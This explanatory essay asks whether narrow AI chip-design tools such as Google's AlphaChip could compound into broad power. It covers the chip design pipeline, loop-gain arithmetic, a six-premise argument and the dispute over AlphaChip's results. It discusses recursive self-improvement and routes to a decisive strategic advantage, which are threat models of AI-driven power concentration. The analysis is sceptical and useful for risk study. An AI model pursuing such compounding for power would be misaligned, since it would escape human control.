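# Narrow AI Capabilities That Compound, Such as AI Chip Design

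## How a chip is designed, and what is meant by a narrow AI system

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, such as placing blocks on a chip, and is of little use for anything else. A general AI system can do most kinds of cognitive work, as large language models increasingly can. Some people who worry about general systems would like developers to build narrow ones instead. A program that can only lay out circuits cannot plan a cyberattack, and its developers can test it on a single job. But AI runs on chips, so a system that only improves chips could make every other AI system cheaper or more capable, including its own successor. The question is whether a narrow skill could lead to broad power in this way, even if developers kept AI narrow for safety. Chip design is a good place to look for an answer because AI tools already do some of the work and there are results to examine.

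Compute is the processing that AI chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Developers use it for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits the data. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. A chip that does more operations per dollar or per watt makes both cheaper.

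"Wide power" is vague. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called its extreme form a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A firm that sold the best AI chips for five years would be rich and have considerable political influence, but it would still be nowhere near that level of power. Anyone who argues that better chips would lead to a decisive strategic advantage has to explain all the steps in between.

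Whether a system is narrow depends on the range of tasks it can do, not on the task it is doing. A program trained only to place memory blocks is narrow, while a language model that writes circuit code is still general because it can also draft a contract. Chip firms now use both kinds, so a success for language models in chip design is weak evidence about what narrow systems could do alone.

### From an idea to a finished layout

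Into the 1970s, engineers drew circuits on paper, and technicians cut the drawings into film with knives. That method would be impossible for a current AI chip such as AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). *The EDA Primer*, the source of that figure, describes thirteen stages between a first plan and volume production. Engineers do this work with electronic design automation (EDA), the software used to design and check chips. Computers have therefore helped design computers for about half a century, and AI tools are entering a loop that already existed.

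Chip design starts with architecture. A team decides what the chip is for, how many units it will have for multiplying matrices (the main operation in a neural network), how much memory it will contain and how wide the paths between its parts will be. The team also sets targets for power, performance and area (PPA), the three measures engineers use to judge a finished design. Area matters partly because more small chips fit on each silicon wafer, which lowers the cost of each chip. The targets conflict because a faster circuit usually needs more power or more space. Designers therefore simulate many combinations before choosing one. Wong and colleagues report growing use of AI at this stage, because software can automatically score each candidate against the PPA targets. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, a Tom's Hardware survey of AI-assisted chips, shows that people still decide what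 to build.

Engineers then write the design as code at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in SystemVerilog. RTL describes which data move between registers (tiny stores of bits) at each tick of the chip's clock, and what the circuits do to the data on the way. In most large chips, only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL is new in-house work. The rest is licensed or reused blocks, such as processor cores from the British firm Arm. Language models can now write and edit RTL.

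Verification, the check that the RTL does what the architects intended, is the largest job in chip design. Engineers simulate the design on tens of thousands of test cases, many with random inputs, and use mathematical proof on blocks small enough to allow it. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 percent of project effort. The 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) put it at roughly half of project time, though Siemens sells verification software and has no reason to understate the figure. AI is widely used at this stage but seldom broadly integrated. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), drawn from the same survey, 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, chiefly for debugging and writing tests, and 9.0 percent called it broadly integrated. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization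 methods as AI, so the 82.8 percent figure may overstate the use of newer tools.

Once the bugs are few enough, the team freezes the RTL and synthesis begins. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections among them. It draws the gates from a library of ready-made "standard cells". The library for the 2-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has tens of thousands of entries. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that machine-learning models can predict how a design will perform before anyone runs the full synthesis.

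Physical design then gives the chip its first detailed shape. In floorplanning, engineers divide the silicon into regions and decide where to put the large blocks, mostly memories. Positioning these blocks is called macro placement, which is what Google's reinforcement-learning system AlphaChip does. After engineers plan the power supply, placement software positions millions of standard cells in the remaining space. Other programs build the network that carries the clock signal, and routing software connects everything through ten to nineteen layers of metal.

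Position matters because signals take time to travel. At 5 gigahertz a clock tick lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, and a signal on the slowest path between two registers has to arrive within that time. In the most advanced processes the wires cause more of the delay than the transistors do, so two badly placed blocks can slow the whole chip. The design steps also depend on one another. *OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on an open platform for physical design, notes that the floorplan constrains placement, which in turn determines how much room and time the clock network and the routing have left. A better macro placement can therefore improve the results of later steps, but it can also make no difference if the later tools would have repaired a worse one.

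AI has a longer record in physical design than in other stages of chip design. Machine-learning models place macros and also predict where wires will crowd together and which signals will arrive late. Chen and colleagues, summarizing a meeting of specialists in December 2024, credited reinforcement learning with "some success" in macro placement. They also listed three limitations: models often failed on designs unlike their training data, chip firms rarely share data, and the techniques did not scale well to detailed routing.

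The last checks before manufacture are called sign-off. Software tests the layout against the factory's design rules, whose manual can exceed 1,000 pages. It also checks that the layout matches the netlist, that every signal arrives on time and that enough voltage reaches every transistor. Engineers have begun to use language models to write some of the rule-checking code. When the design passes, the team sends the finished file to the factory. This step is called tape-out, a name that dates from the use of magnetic tape. Once the factory has made its photomasks, the stencils for printing each layer, changing the design means losing "a huge amount of money", according to the introductory essay *How a chip is designed*.

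### From the factory to the data centre

The factory takes each wafer through thousands of processing steps, and published times for this differ. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one passage and three to four months for fabrication in another. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff) models how long chips take to reach the market and assumes 12 weeks for older processes and 20 for a 5-nanometre one, plus six weeks for testing and packaging. Customers can pay for priority and save several weeks. AI is also used at this stage to spot patterns that are likely to print badly and to help raise the yield, the share of dies that work.

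A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and lithography machines cannot print one larger than 26 by 33 millimetres. Makers of large AI chips get around this limit by joining several dies in one package. Because the processor cannot calculate faster than data reaches it, they place stacks of high-bandwidth memory close to it.

Engineers then test the chip and usually find something wrong. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Engineers can use firmware to work around some faults, but others require a new version of the chip, which adds months. A full set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. Chips that pass go onto boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into a data centre with its own networks,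 power supply and cooling. Software teams start work long before the silicon arrives, using emulators that imitate the unfinished chip, so that drivers and operating systems are nearly ready when it does.

### Time, money and labour

There are almost no reliable public figures for how long each design stage takes. Ning and colleagues model design time as a separate constant for each chip because they could find no simple relation between an architecture and its design time. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by the venture capital firm Sequoia, puts the whole process at 18 to 36 months for leading-edge chips. The page announces an investment in a company that aims to automate chip design, so a long estimate helps Sequoia's case. OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño, a chip it designed with AI assistance.

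Manufacturing time is easier to estimate than design time, and AI design tools do not shorten it. Even if these tools cut design time to zero, a 5-nanometre chip would still need about 26 weeks for fabrication and packaging, according to figures from Ning and colleagues. That estimate assumes that there is no queue at the factory and that the chip does not need a second attempt.

Human labour's share of a chip's one-time cost depends heavily on the chip. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an academic model of the one-time costs of custom chips, estimates $8.6 million for a neural-network chip on a 16-nanometre process. Adding up the entries in its tables gives roughly $1 million (12 percent) for engineers and $5.7 million (about two thirds) for masks. Software licences and licensed blocks account for most of the rest. But this is a small design, with one unit copied many times,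 and needs only about six person-years of work.

Sequoia estimates that a flagship AI processor built at 3 nanometres costs $600 million to $650 million to design, with labour making up 50 to 70 percent of the total. Sequoia is an interested source, so its figures call for caution, but engineering sources also suggest that design work accounts for most of the cost. Wong and colleagues put a new design at hundreds of millions of dollars and its masks at tens of millions, so masks have become a minor part of the total. David Wentzlaff, a computer engineer at Princeton, described the same shift from fabrication towards design and verification in Princeton Engineering's *Open-source platform breaks a bottleneck for high-tech chip design* (2023). Labour probably makes up about half the development cost of a leading chip, though nobody has published accounts that would confirm this.

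Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and design productivity by about 20 percent. At those rates, the effort needed to design each new chip rises by a quarter every year. Some of the effort AI saves will therefore only offset that increase, and design times will shorten only if AI saves more than that.

For the largest AI companies, the cost of designing a chip is small compared with the cost of running AI. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), a proposal for language-model hardware, estimated the one-time cost of a 7-nanometre chip at about $35 million, including labour, and the yearly cost of running ChatGPT on graphics processors at $255 million. A custom chip would have recovered its development cost if it were 1.14 times as cost-effective as those processors. Both figures have surely grown since then, but the comparison explains why a company with that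 much traffic would pay for a modest improvement.

### Who does what

Few firms cover more than one part of this chain. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but own no chip factories. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the EDA software. TSMC is the largest of the foundries, the companies that manufacture other firms' designs. In 2022 the top five foundries earned over 90 percent of the market's revenue, according to Ning and colleagues, and only three firms were known to manufacture at scale below 10 nanometres. Foundries depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced processes require. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. The foundry or specialist firms do the packaging.

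A chip designer needs the foundry's help long before tape-out. The foundry supplies a process design kit, a confidential package of rules and models that EDA software needs to produce a manufacturable layout. Its closest partners, such as Apple, AMD and Nvidia, see early versions three years or more before production, while ordinary customers wait longer and accept the rules as written. Designers also have to reserve wafers, memory and packaging well in advance. Better design software does not get a company this capacity any sooner, and a new foundry takes three to four years to build.

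## One-shot advantages and advantages that feed their own growth

A company with better design software waits for wafers like everyone else, but its chips may be faster or cheaper than its rivals' chips. If those chips help it design the next ones, the advantage compounds, because the gain improves the company's means of making further gains of the same kind. Otherwise, the company has a one-shot advantage, which improves its position once but doesn't lead to further gains.

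Loop gain measures the strength of compounding, which can be very weak. It is the proportional improvement that one round of work causes in the next, divided by the improvement in the first round. If a 10% better chip helps engineers make the next chip 5% better than it would otherwise have been, the loop gain is 0.5.

At that loop gain, the 5% brings 2.5%, which brings 1.25%, and so on. Successive percentage gains multiply, so they are easier to add on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of about 10% counts as 0.10. The series 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on never adds up to more than 0.20, which is a gain of about 22%. For any loop gain below 1, the total on this scale is the first gain divided by one minus the loop gain. With a loop gain of 1, every round brings another 10% without end. The table shows what the same first gain of 10% leads to at different loop gains.

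| Loop gain | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.21 times | 1.22 times | 1.22 times |
| 0.9 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 7.4 times | none |
| 1.1 | 1.8 times | about 300 times | none |

A one-shot gain has a loop gain of zero. A fading loop has a loop gain between 0 and 1, so each round returns less than the last. A self-sustaining loop has a loop gain of 1 or more, and above 1 each round returns more than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure and also draws the line at 1, but it calls exactly 1 a knife-edge and reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for values above it. Early rounds look much alike just below and just above 1. After five rounds, loop gains of 0.9 and 1.1 give totals of 1.5 and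 1.8, and an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other.

The table covers a single push, but in a real industry engineers bring new ideas to every round. Suppose they add 10% a round themselves and the loop gain is 0.5. Progress then settles at about 20% a round, half from the engineers' new work and half carried over by the loop from the previous round's progress. A fading loop can therefore double an industry's pace for as long as people keep working, though its gains would die out if they stopped.

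The first nuclear reactor behaved in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on whether AI could repeatedly improve itself, describes how Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a few inches at a time. At first, the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off, because each neutron led to less than one new neutron on average. When that average, called k, reached 1.0006, the count kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late, which slowed the growth. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

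Loop gain, like k, is measured per round rather than per year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on AI that helps to build better AI, calls the length of a round the generation time and notes that it could be months or years. A chip loop that returned 10% every two years would sustain itself, but it would take about fourteen years to produce a doubling. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled every eighteen months to two years. A loop could therefore sustain itself and still add little to ordinary progress.

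### Self-improvement and growth are different things

Self-improvement and compounding can each occur without the other. A system improves itself directly if it rewrites its own code, and indirectly if it improves an input, such as chips, that later systems use. Yudkowsky counts both as self-improvement, and his examples include an AI that builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy server time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses a broad definition, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. These definitions suit works that survey every possible loop, but under them we can't infer anything about a chip-design tool's loop gain from the label "recursively self-improving".

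How directly a capability feeds its own growth affects how long each round takes. Forethought's essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. It estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, less time than manufacturing a new chip, let alone building a factory. The indirect routes, through chips and factories, also involve other companies, which may want a share of the gain.

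A gain can change the level of a capability or its rate of growth. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains the difference with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. He has used his earnings to increase his earnings, but his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his holding and the interest on it would both grow by 4% a year. To tell the cases apart, Yudkowsky imagines that the man unexpectedly receives $10,000. The windfall raises his later earnings if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but it makes no lasting difference to them if he buys the same small bond every year regardless.

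### Four hard cases

A secret that loses its value once used, such as an unknown flaw in a rival's software, gives only a one-shot advantage, because the rival repairs the flaw after the attack. This is true however much the attack gains, since the size of a gain doesn't affect its loop gain. A method for finding such flaws can be used again, and it would compound if the flaws it found helped its owner improve the method.

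A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine, and an optimizing compiler also makes the result run faster. A programmer can run one on its own source code. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) points out that this normally works only once. The new compiler runs faster but does the same job, so when it compiles itself again it produces the same output as before. He then considers a compiler that always runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. A faster version of that compiler would try more of them. If the first pass made it 20% faster, the second might bring the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, with a ceiling of 25%. The loop gain is about 0.2, even though the compiler is working on nothing but itself. (Yudkowsky admits that the arithmetic is unrealistically neat.)

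The same essay describes a less tidy example from the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO. It worked with rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules it used for rewriting rules. Lenat applied it to circuit design, among other things, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller. Few systems have improved themselves more directly, but EURISKO's improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules.

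A layout tool that runs no better on the chips it helped to design can look from outside as if its advantage compounds. Suppose it makes every chip 3% faster than engineers could have made it without the tool. After five generations, the newest chip is still 3% faster than it would have been, not 16%, because the tool starts each layout afresh and provides the same one-shot gain each time. For the advantage to compound, the faster chips would have to improve the tool, perhaps by letting it try more layouts overnight or by making a stronger version affordable to train. The extra computing would also have to produce better layouts, which it will not do if the tool already finds nearly the best ones.

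In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky applied his windfall test to Intel, whose engineers already used computers to design computers. He said he did not work at Intel, but guessed that machines from ten years in the future would shorten the eighteen-month doubling time of Moore's law to about seventeen months, and machines from ten years in the past would lengthen it to about nineteen. Since ten years of eighteen-month doublings multiply computing power roughly a hundredfold, his guess implies that doubling the engineers' computing power would speed up their progress by a little under 1%. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use a cluster of them.

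The guess is about people who use computers as tools. The essay also describes a contrasting case in which the researchers are themselves software running on the chips, with robots that speed up to match. Chips 64 times as fast would then make research 64 times as fast. An AI design system falls somewhere between these extremes. It runs on chips, so better chips let it do more work, but the factory and the engineers who check its output do not speed up with it. The loop gain depends heavily on where the system falls between the extremes, and a 2008 guess about human engineers is not enough to determine that.

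Profit is the hardest case to classify, because a company can reinvest the proceeds of almost any advantage. A firm that sells more chips because of a better layout can hire more engineers. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of loop in their model and think it is clearly already at work in AI firms, which use their growing revenue to buy more chips and data. Suppose a 10% better chip lets a firm spend 5% more on research, and the extra research makes the next chip 1% better. The loop gain is 0.1, so over all rounds reinvestment adds about a ninth to the original improvement. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson made the related point that the causes of growth can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate.

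The difference between one-shot and compounding advantages is therefore a matter of degree. Few commercial advantages have a loop gain of exactly zero, so showing that a chip tool "feeds back" into AI proves very little. Anyone who thinks the feedback is important has to estimate its size and compare it with what rivals get from reinvesting their own profits. It also helps to separate feedback through money, which any profitable product has, from feedback through the technology itself. It still seems reasonable to call an advantage one-shot if its only feedback is through money and its loop gain is close to zero.

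### The argument in six premises

The claim that a narrow lead can compound into general power rests on six premises:

1. A narrow system does some upstream task, such as chip layout, better than the best alternative.
2. The gain survives the later stages of design and manufacture, and gives its holder more usable compute.
3. More compute makes the next round of that upstream work better.
4. The loop gain is high enough.
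5. The holder keeps the gain from its rivals.
6. The holder can convert the compute into general capability.

The "best alternative" in the first premise includes general language models as well as engineers with ordinary EDA software. If a general model turns out to be the better layout tool, a dangerous loop may still exist, but a narrow system is no longer driving it.

The fourth premise depends heavily on the second and third. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. If a 10% better layout yields 5% more compute, and 5% more compute makes the next layout 1% better, the links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 and the loop gain is 0.1. One weak link makes a loop fade unless another link is strong enough to compensate. The strengths of parallel loops add, which puts narrow systems at a disadvantage. A program that only places blocks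 has one route by which extra compute can help the next round, and it would have more if it could also write RTL, find bugs and improve the training software.

Loop gain can also fall over successive rounds. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in AI software, and both apply to chips. First, there may be little room left to improve. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Second, there may be a bottleneck elsewhere. If a job has two necessary parts that cost the same and AI improves only one of them, cutting that part's cost to zero only halves the total. In both cases, progress comes quickly and then slows, so a high loop gain in the first two rounds is weak evidence that it will still be high in the tenth.

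Most of the published dispute about the fourth premise concerns general AI. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an online essay, argues that each further improvement is likely to take more effort, so the loop may converge instead of running away. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind predictions of runaway self-improvement lack adequate support. Forethought is more optimistic and thinks the chip-technology loop would probably accelerate. But its forecast assumes that AI has taken over all the intellectual work of chip research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which is far beyond anything a layout tool could do. The forecast therefore gives very little support to the narrow version of the argument.

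How high the loop gain must be depends on what the holder wants. Growth without limit requires a loop gain of at least 1, but a lead over rivals does not. A loop gain of 0.9 eventually turns an initial 10% improvement into a factor of 2.7, which might be enough if rivals made no progress, though they probably would. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky answers Hanson's question of why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped to build tools for building better tools, did not take over the world. Part of his answer is that the loop gain was below 1, and the other part is that Engelbart could not stop other people from using what he had learned. Gains from chip design spread even more widely, because the designer depends on foundries and equipment makers. Forethought expects a chip-technology loop to distribute power among companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea,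 Japan and the Netherlands, whereas a loop in software alone could concentrate it in a single firm.

The sixth premise can fail even when the loop runs well. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI rapidly gets better at the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms, while the broad skills that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop does not include the broad skills, so the loop could accelerate without them. Similarly, a company could end up with excellent chip layouts and a great deal of compute but lack the data or methods to build a capable general system.

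Only the strongest conclusion, that a narrow lead would compound into general power for its holder, requires all six premises. If the first five hold, a company would have a growing lead in chips. If only the first, second and fifth hold, its lead would be steady, which could be worth a lot of money. If the first four hold but the fifth does not, the whole industry speeds up and no single company pulls ahead.

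The conclusion that matters most to people who favour narrow AI on safety grounds needs only the first, second and sixth. If narrow tools yield more compute, and compute converts into general capability, those tools make general AI cheaper for whoever builds it. Even a one-shot gain would do this, and if the gain leaked to everyone, general AI would become cheaper for more developers.

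## How AlphaChip places the blocks of a chip

Google has used AlphaChip, its narrow system for macro placement, on several generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google uses these chips for its large AI models, so any gain from AlphaChip could benefit general AI. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described the method in *Nature*, and Google named it AlphaChip three years later.

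A large chip has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block contains up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. AlphaChip arranges the macros inside one block at a time. The number of possible arrangements is enormous. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 cells, while the game of Go has about 10^360 positions.

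### From netlist to layout

The method starts from the netlist, which Mirhoseini and colleagues treat as a graph, with the macros and standard cells as nodes and the wires as links. Millions of nodes would be too many to handle, so a program called hMETIS first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters in a way that keeps the number of wires between clusters low.

The software then lays a grid over the block, usually with about 30 rows and 30 columns, and at most 128 of each. It places the macros from largest to smallest to reduce the chance that no room is left for a large one.

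A neural network chooses a grid cell for each macro in turn. One part, a graph neural network, describes every node with 32 numbers, initially based on simple facts such as the node's type and size. It repeatedly updates each link using the two nodes that the link joins, and each node using the average of its links, so that a node's numbers also come to reflect its neighbours. A second part, the policy network, uses these numbers to give every grid cell a probability. The software rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or crowd the area too much, then picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by probability.

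Once all the macros are placed, a simpler method called force-directed placement positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls its two ends together, adds a force that pushes overlapping items apart, and moves everything a little at a time. The layout is then complete enough to score. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the clusters.

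The network's reward is zero after every macro except the last, when it is the negative of an estimated cost, so a layout with a lower estimated cost earns a higher reward. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to higher rewards more likely. A single reward at the end doesn't show which of a hundred placements was a mistake, so another network predicts the final reward from the partial layout. If the actual reward is higher than predicted, the training algorithm makes the choices that led to it more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. The algorithm also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, so a single lucky layout has only a small effect.

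### The proxy cost

An accurate score would come from commercial EDA software, which can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout. The network needs tens of thousands of examples. Even 10,000 evaluations of that length would take 82 years if Google ran them one after another. AlphaChip therefore uses a proxy cost, a quick estimate with three parts:

Proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

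Google released its code under the name Circuit Training, but supplied the cost calculation only as a compiled program. TILOS's *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, documentation from a research institute that rebuilt the calculation with help from Google engineers, explains the parts:

- **Wirelength:** For each connection, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all its end points and adds the rectangle's width and height. A rectangle of 300 by 200 micrometres counts as 500. The program averages this over all connections and divides by the width plus the height of the whole block.
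- **Density:** This is half the average fullness of the fullest 10% of grid cells. The halving corrects for the way clustering inflates the standard cells.
- **Congestion:** The program estimates how much of the room for wires is taken in each grid cell, horizontally and vertically, and averages the most crowded 5% of these values.

Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, is the public test case. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised, took a network that Google had already trained and trained it further on Google's version of Ariane. The resulting layout had a wirelength cost of 0.092, a density cost of 0.509 and a congestion cost of 0.829:

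0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.761

The average connection spans about 9% of the block's width plus height, and wires fill roughly 83% of the room available for them in the most crowded places. Google's reference run on the same design comes to 0.787 with the same weights, slightly worse.

The score depends heavily on the weights. Google engineers told the outside researchers that they use 1, 0.5 and 0.5 internally, but the released code gives density a weight of 1 by default, which would raise the Ariane score to about 1.02. The *Nature* paper uses 0.01 for both density and congestion. Those weights would lower the score to 0.105 and raise wirelength's share of it from 12% to 87%. Scores are comparable only if the weights match, and a network trained with one set may produce layouts that score poorly under another.

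A low proxy cost is useful only if it predicts a good finished chip. Mirhoseini and colleagues chose wirelength partly because it correlates with power and timing, which AlphaChip doesn't optimize directly. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean acknowledge that proxy costs are often only weakly correlated with the real target, and compare them to the next-word prediction used to train language models.

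### Pre-training and fine-tuning

AlphaChip applies what it learned from earlier blocks to each new one, while older placement programs start from scratch each time. Goldie and colleagues call this the method's key advantage.

Mirhoseini and colleagues first generated 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, and trained a network to predict their scores. This showed them which graph network design worked best on unfamiliar blocks. They then pre-trained the full system by reinforcement learning on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. The pre-trained network can produce a layout for a new block in less than a second. Engineers usually get a better layout by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing its training on the new block alone. In the *Nature* experiments, this took up to six hours on 16 graphics processors.

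On Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. Mirhoseini and colleagues also pre-trained on 2, 5 and 20 blocks, and the larger sets gave better layouts of an unseen block after the same amount of fine-tuning. The network pre-trained on only two blocks soon became too specialized, and its layouts of the unseen block got worse.

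### What Google claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. That time covers only fine-tuning. Pre-training takes additional time, though one round can serve many blocks. The full production process took eight hours on average. The human layouts took months according to the main text, and "several weeks" according to the caption of one example.

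The main evidence is a comparison of AlphaChip's layouts for five TPU blocks with the layouts that engineers had made for the previous TPU. Lower is better in every column, and the last column shows how late the latest signal arrives, in picoseconds.

| Block | Wirelength in metres (human / AlphaChip) | Power in watts (human / AlphaChip) | Lateness (human / AlphaChip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.12 / 51.29 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 136 / 84 |
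| 2 | 62.92 / 59.11 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 75 / 59 |
| 3 | 20.74 / 20.80 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 18 / 11 |
| 4 | 29.16 / 28.50 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 58 / 52 |
| 5 | 37.99 / 36.59 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 107 / 68 |

Over all five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used 2.8% less wire and 3.8% less power than the human experts' layouts, and most of both savings came from block 2. The latest signal was less late on every block, but the total lateness of all signals was worse on three, and horizontal congestion was worse on four, though still within the acceptable limit. "Comparable" describes most of these results better than "superior". Mirhoseini and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the TPU team supplied the human figures and may have measured them with a slightly different version of the EDA software.

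Goldie and colleagues also report a test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing how they had been made, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placement program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and its layouts ranked first more often than those made by human experts. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing comparisons with named commercial tools, so outsiders can't check these results. Cheng and colleagues dispute that AlphaChip is better than older software or human experts.

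### Use in Google's chips and elsewhere

Goldie and colleagues say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements. Its use then grew with each TPU generation. The table combines their dates and block counts with the wirelength savings from a chart in Google DeepMind's 2024 post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, as reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

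| Chip | Tape-out | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Wirelength saving against human layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | between 3.2% and 6.2% |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

The v5p range follows from Goldie and colleagues' statement that AlphaChip's margin over human experts widened with each generation. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips. Google DeepMind says this sped up development and improved the chips' power consumption, performance and area, but gives no figures.

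The 6.2% saving in wire is an average for the blocks AlphaChip placed, and it doesn't make a chip 6.2% faster or cheaper to run. Google has not published a conversion of that saving into speed or energy for the whole TPU. The second premise of the compounding argument, that the gain survives and yields more usable compute, depends on that conversion.

### The two loops

Google describes two ways in which AlphaChip's gains could lead to further gains. The first is that AlphaChip learns from the blocks it lays out, so it should do better on the next chip. The growing wirelength savings are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because Google's engineers also improved the software over the same years and each generation of chips had different blocks.

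This loop also compounds less than it seems to. AlphaChip trains on the netlists of earlier chips, which would exist even if people had laid out every block by hand. The published method doesn't learn from how good the finished chips were, so a better layout of one TPU does little to improve the next. New training data also arrives only as fast as Google designs chips, and the three tape-outs in the table were about 13 months apart.

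Faster chips could help AlphaChip more directly by giving it more compute. Goldie and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment in which using more graphics processors led to faster training and better layouts. But a company like Google can already afford far more compute than 16 processors provide in six hours, so it hardly needs a better TPU to run AlphaChip for longer. In the *Nature* experiments, AlphaChip ran on Nvidia processors, not TPUs.

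The second loop involves the chips themselves, since Google trains models such as Gemini on TPUs and better TPUs should lead to better models. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first version of the *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues hoped for a relationship between hardware and AI "with each fueling advances in the other". They argued that because chips take so long to design, engineers have to guess what AI models will need two to five years ahead, and that faster design would let hardware keep up.

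AlphaChip may contribute to the second loop, but a better Gemini doesn't make AlphaChip any better at placing macros. The loop closes only if the new models improve chip design in some other way, perhaps by writing RTL or helping engineers find bugs, or if Google spends the money they earn on better chips.

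## The dispute over AlphaChip's results

The first premise of the compounding argument is that a narrow system does some upstream task better than the best alternative. Google's evidence that AlphaChip does so comes from its own TPU blocks, which outsiders can't examine. Researchers who ran Google's released code on public designs usually got worse layouts than they did with older methods, and Google replied that they had run it badly. Much of the dispute since then has been about who behaved improperly, which has little bearing on the premise but helps explain why there are so few neutral results.

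### How the dispute unfolded

The first challenge came from a second team of Google researchers, working with outside co-authors. "Stronger Baselines", their paper, claimed that simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s, beat AlphaChip when properly set up. In *The False Dawn*, a later review of the evidence, the chip-layout specialist Igor Markov (2023) reports that the team tested on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM, so these critics had access to Google's own designs. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than a layout made by RePlAce, an academic placement program.

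In February 2022 a Google committee refused to approve the paper for publication. Goldie and colleagues say the committee decided that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee one-line scripts that got much better results from AlphaChip than the second team had reported.

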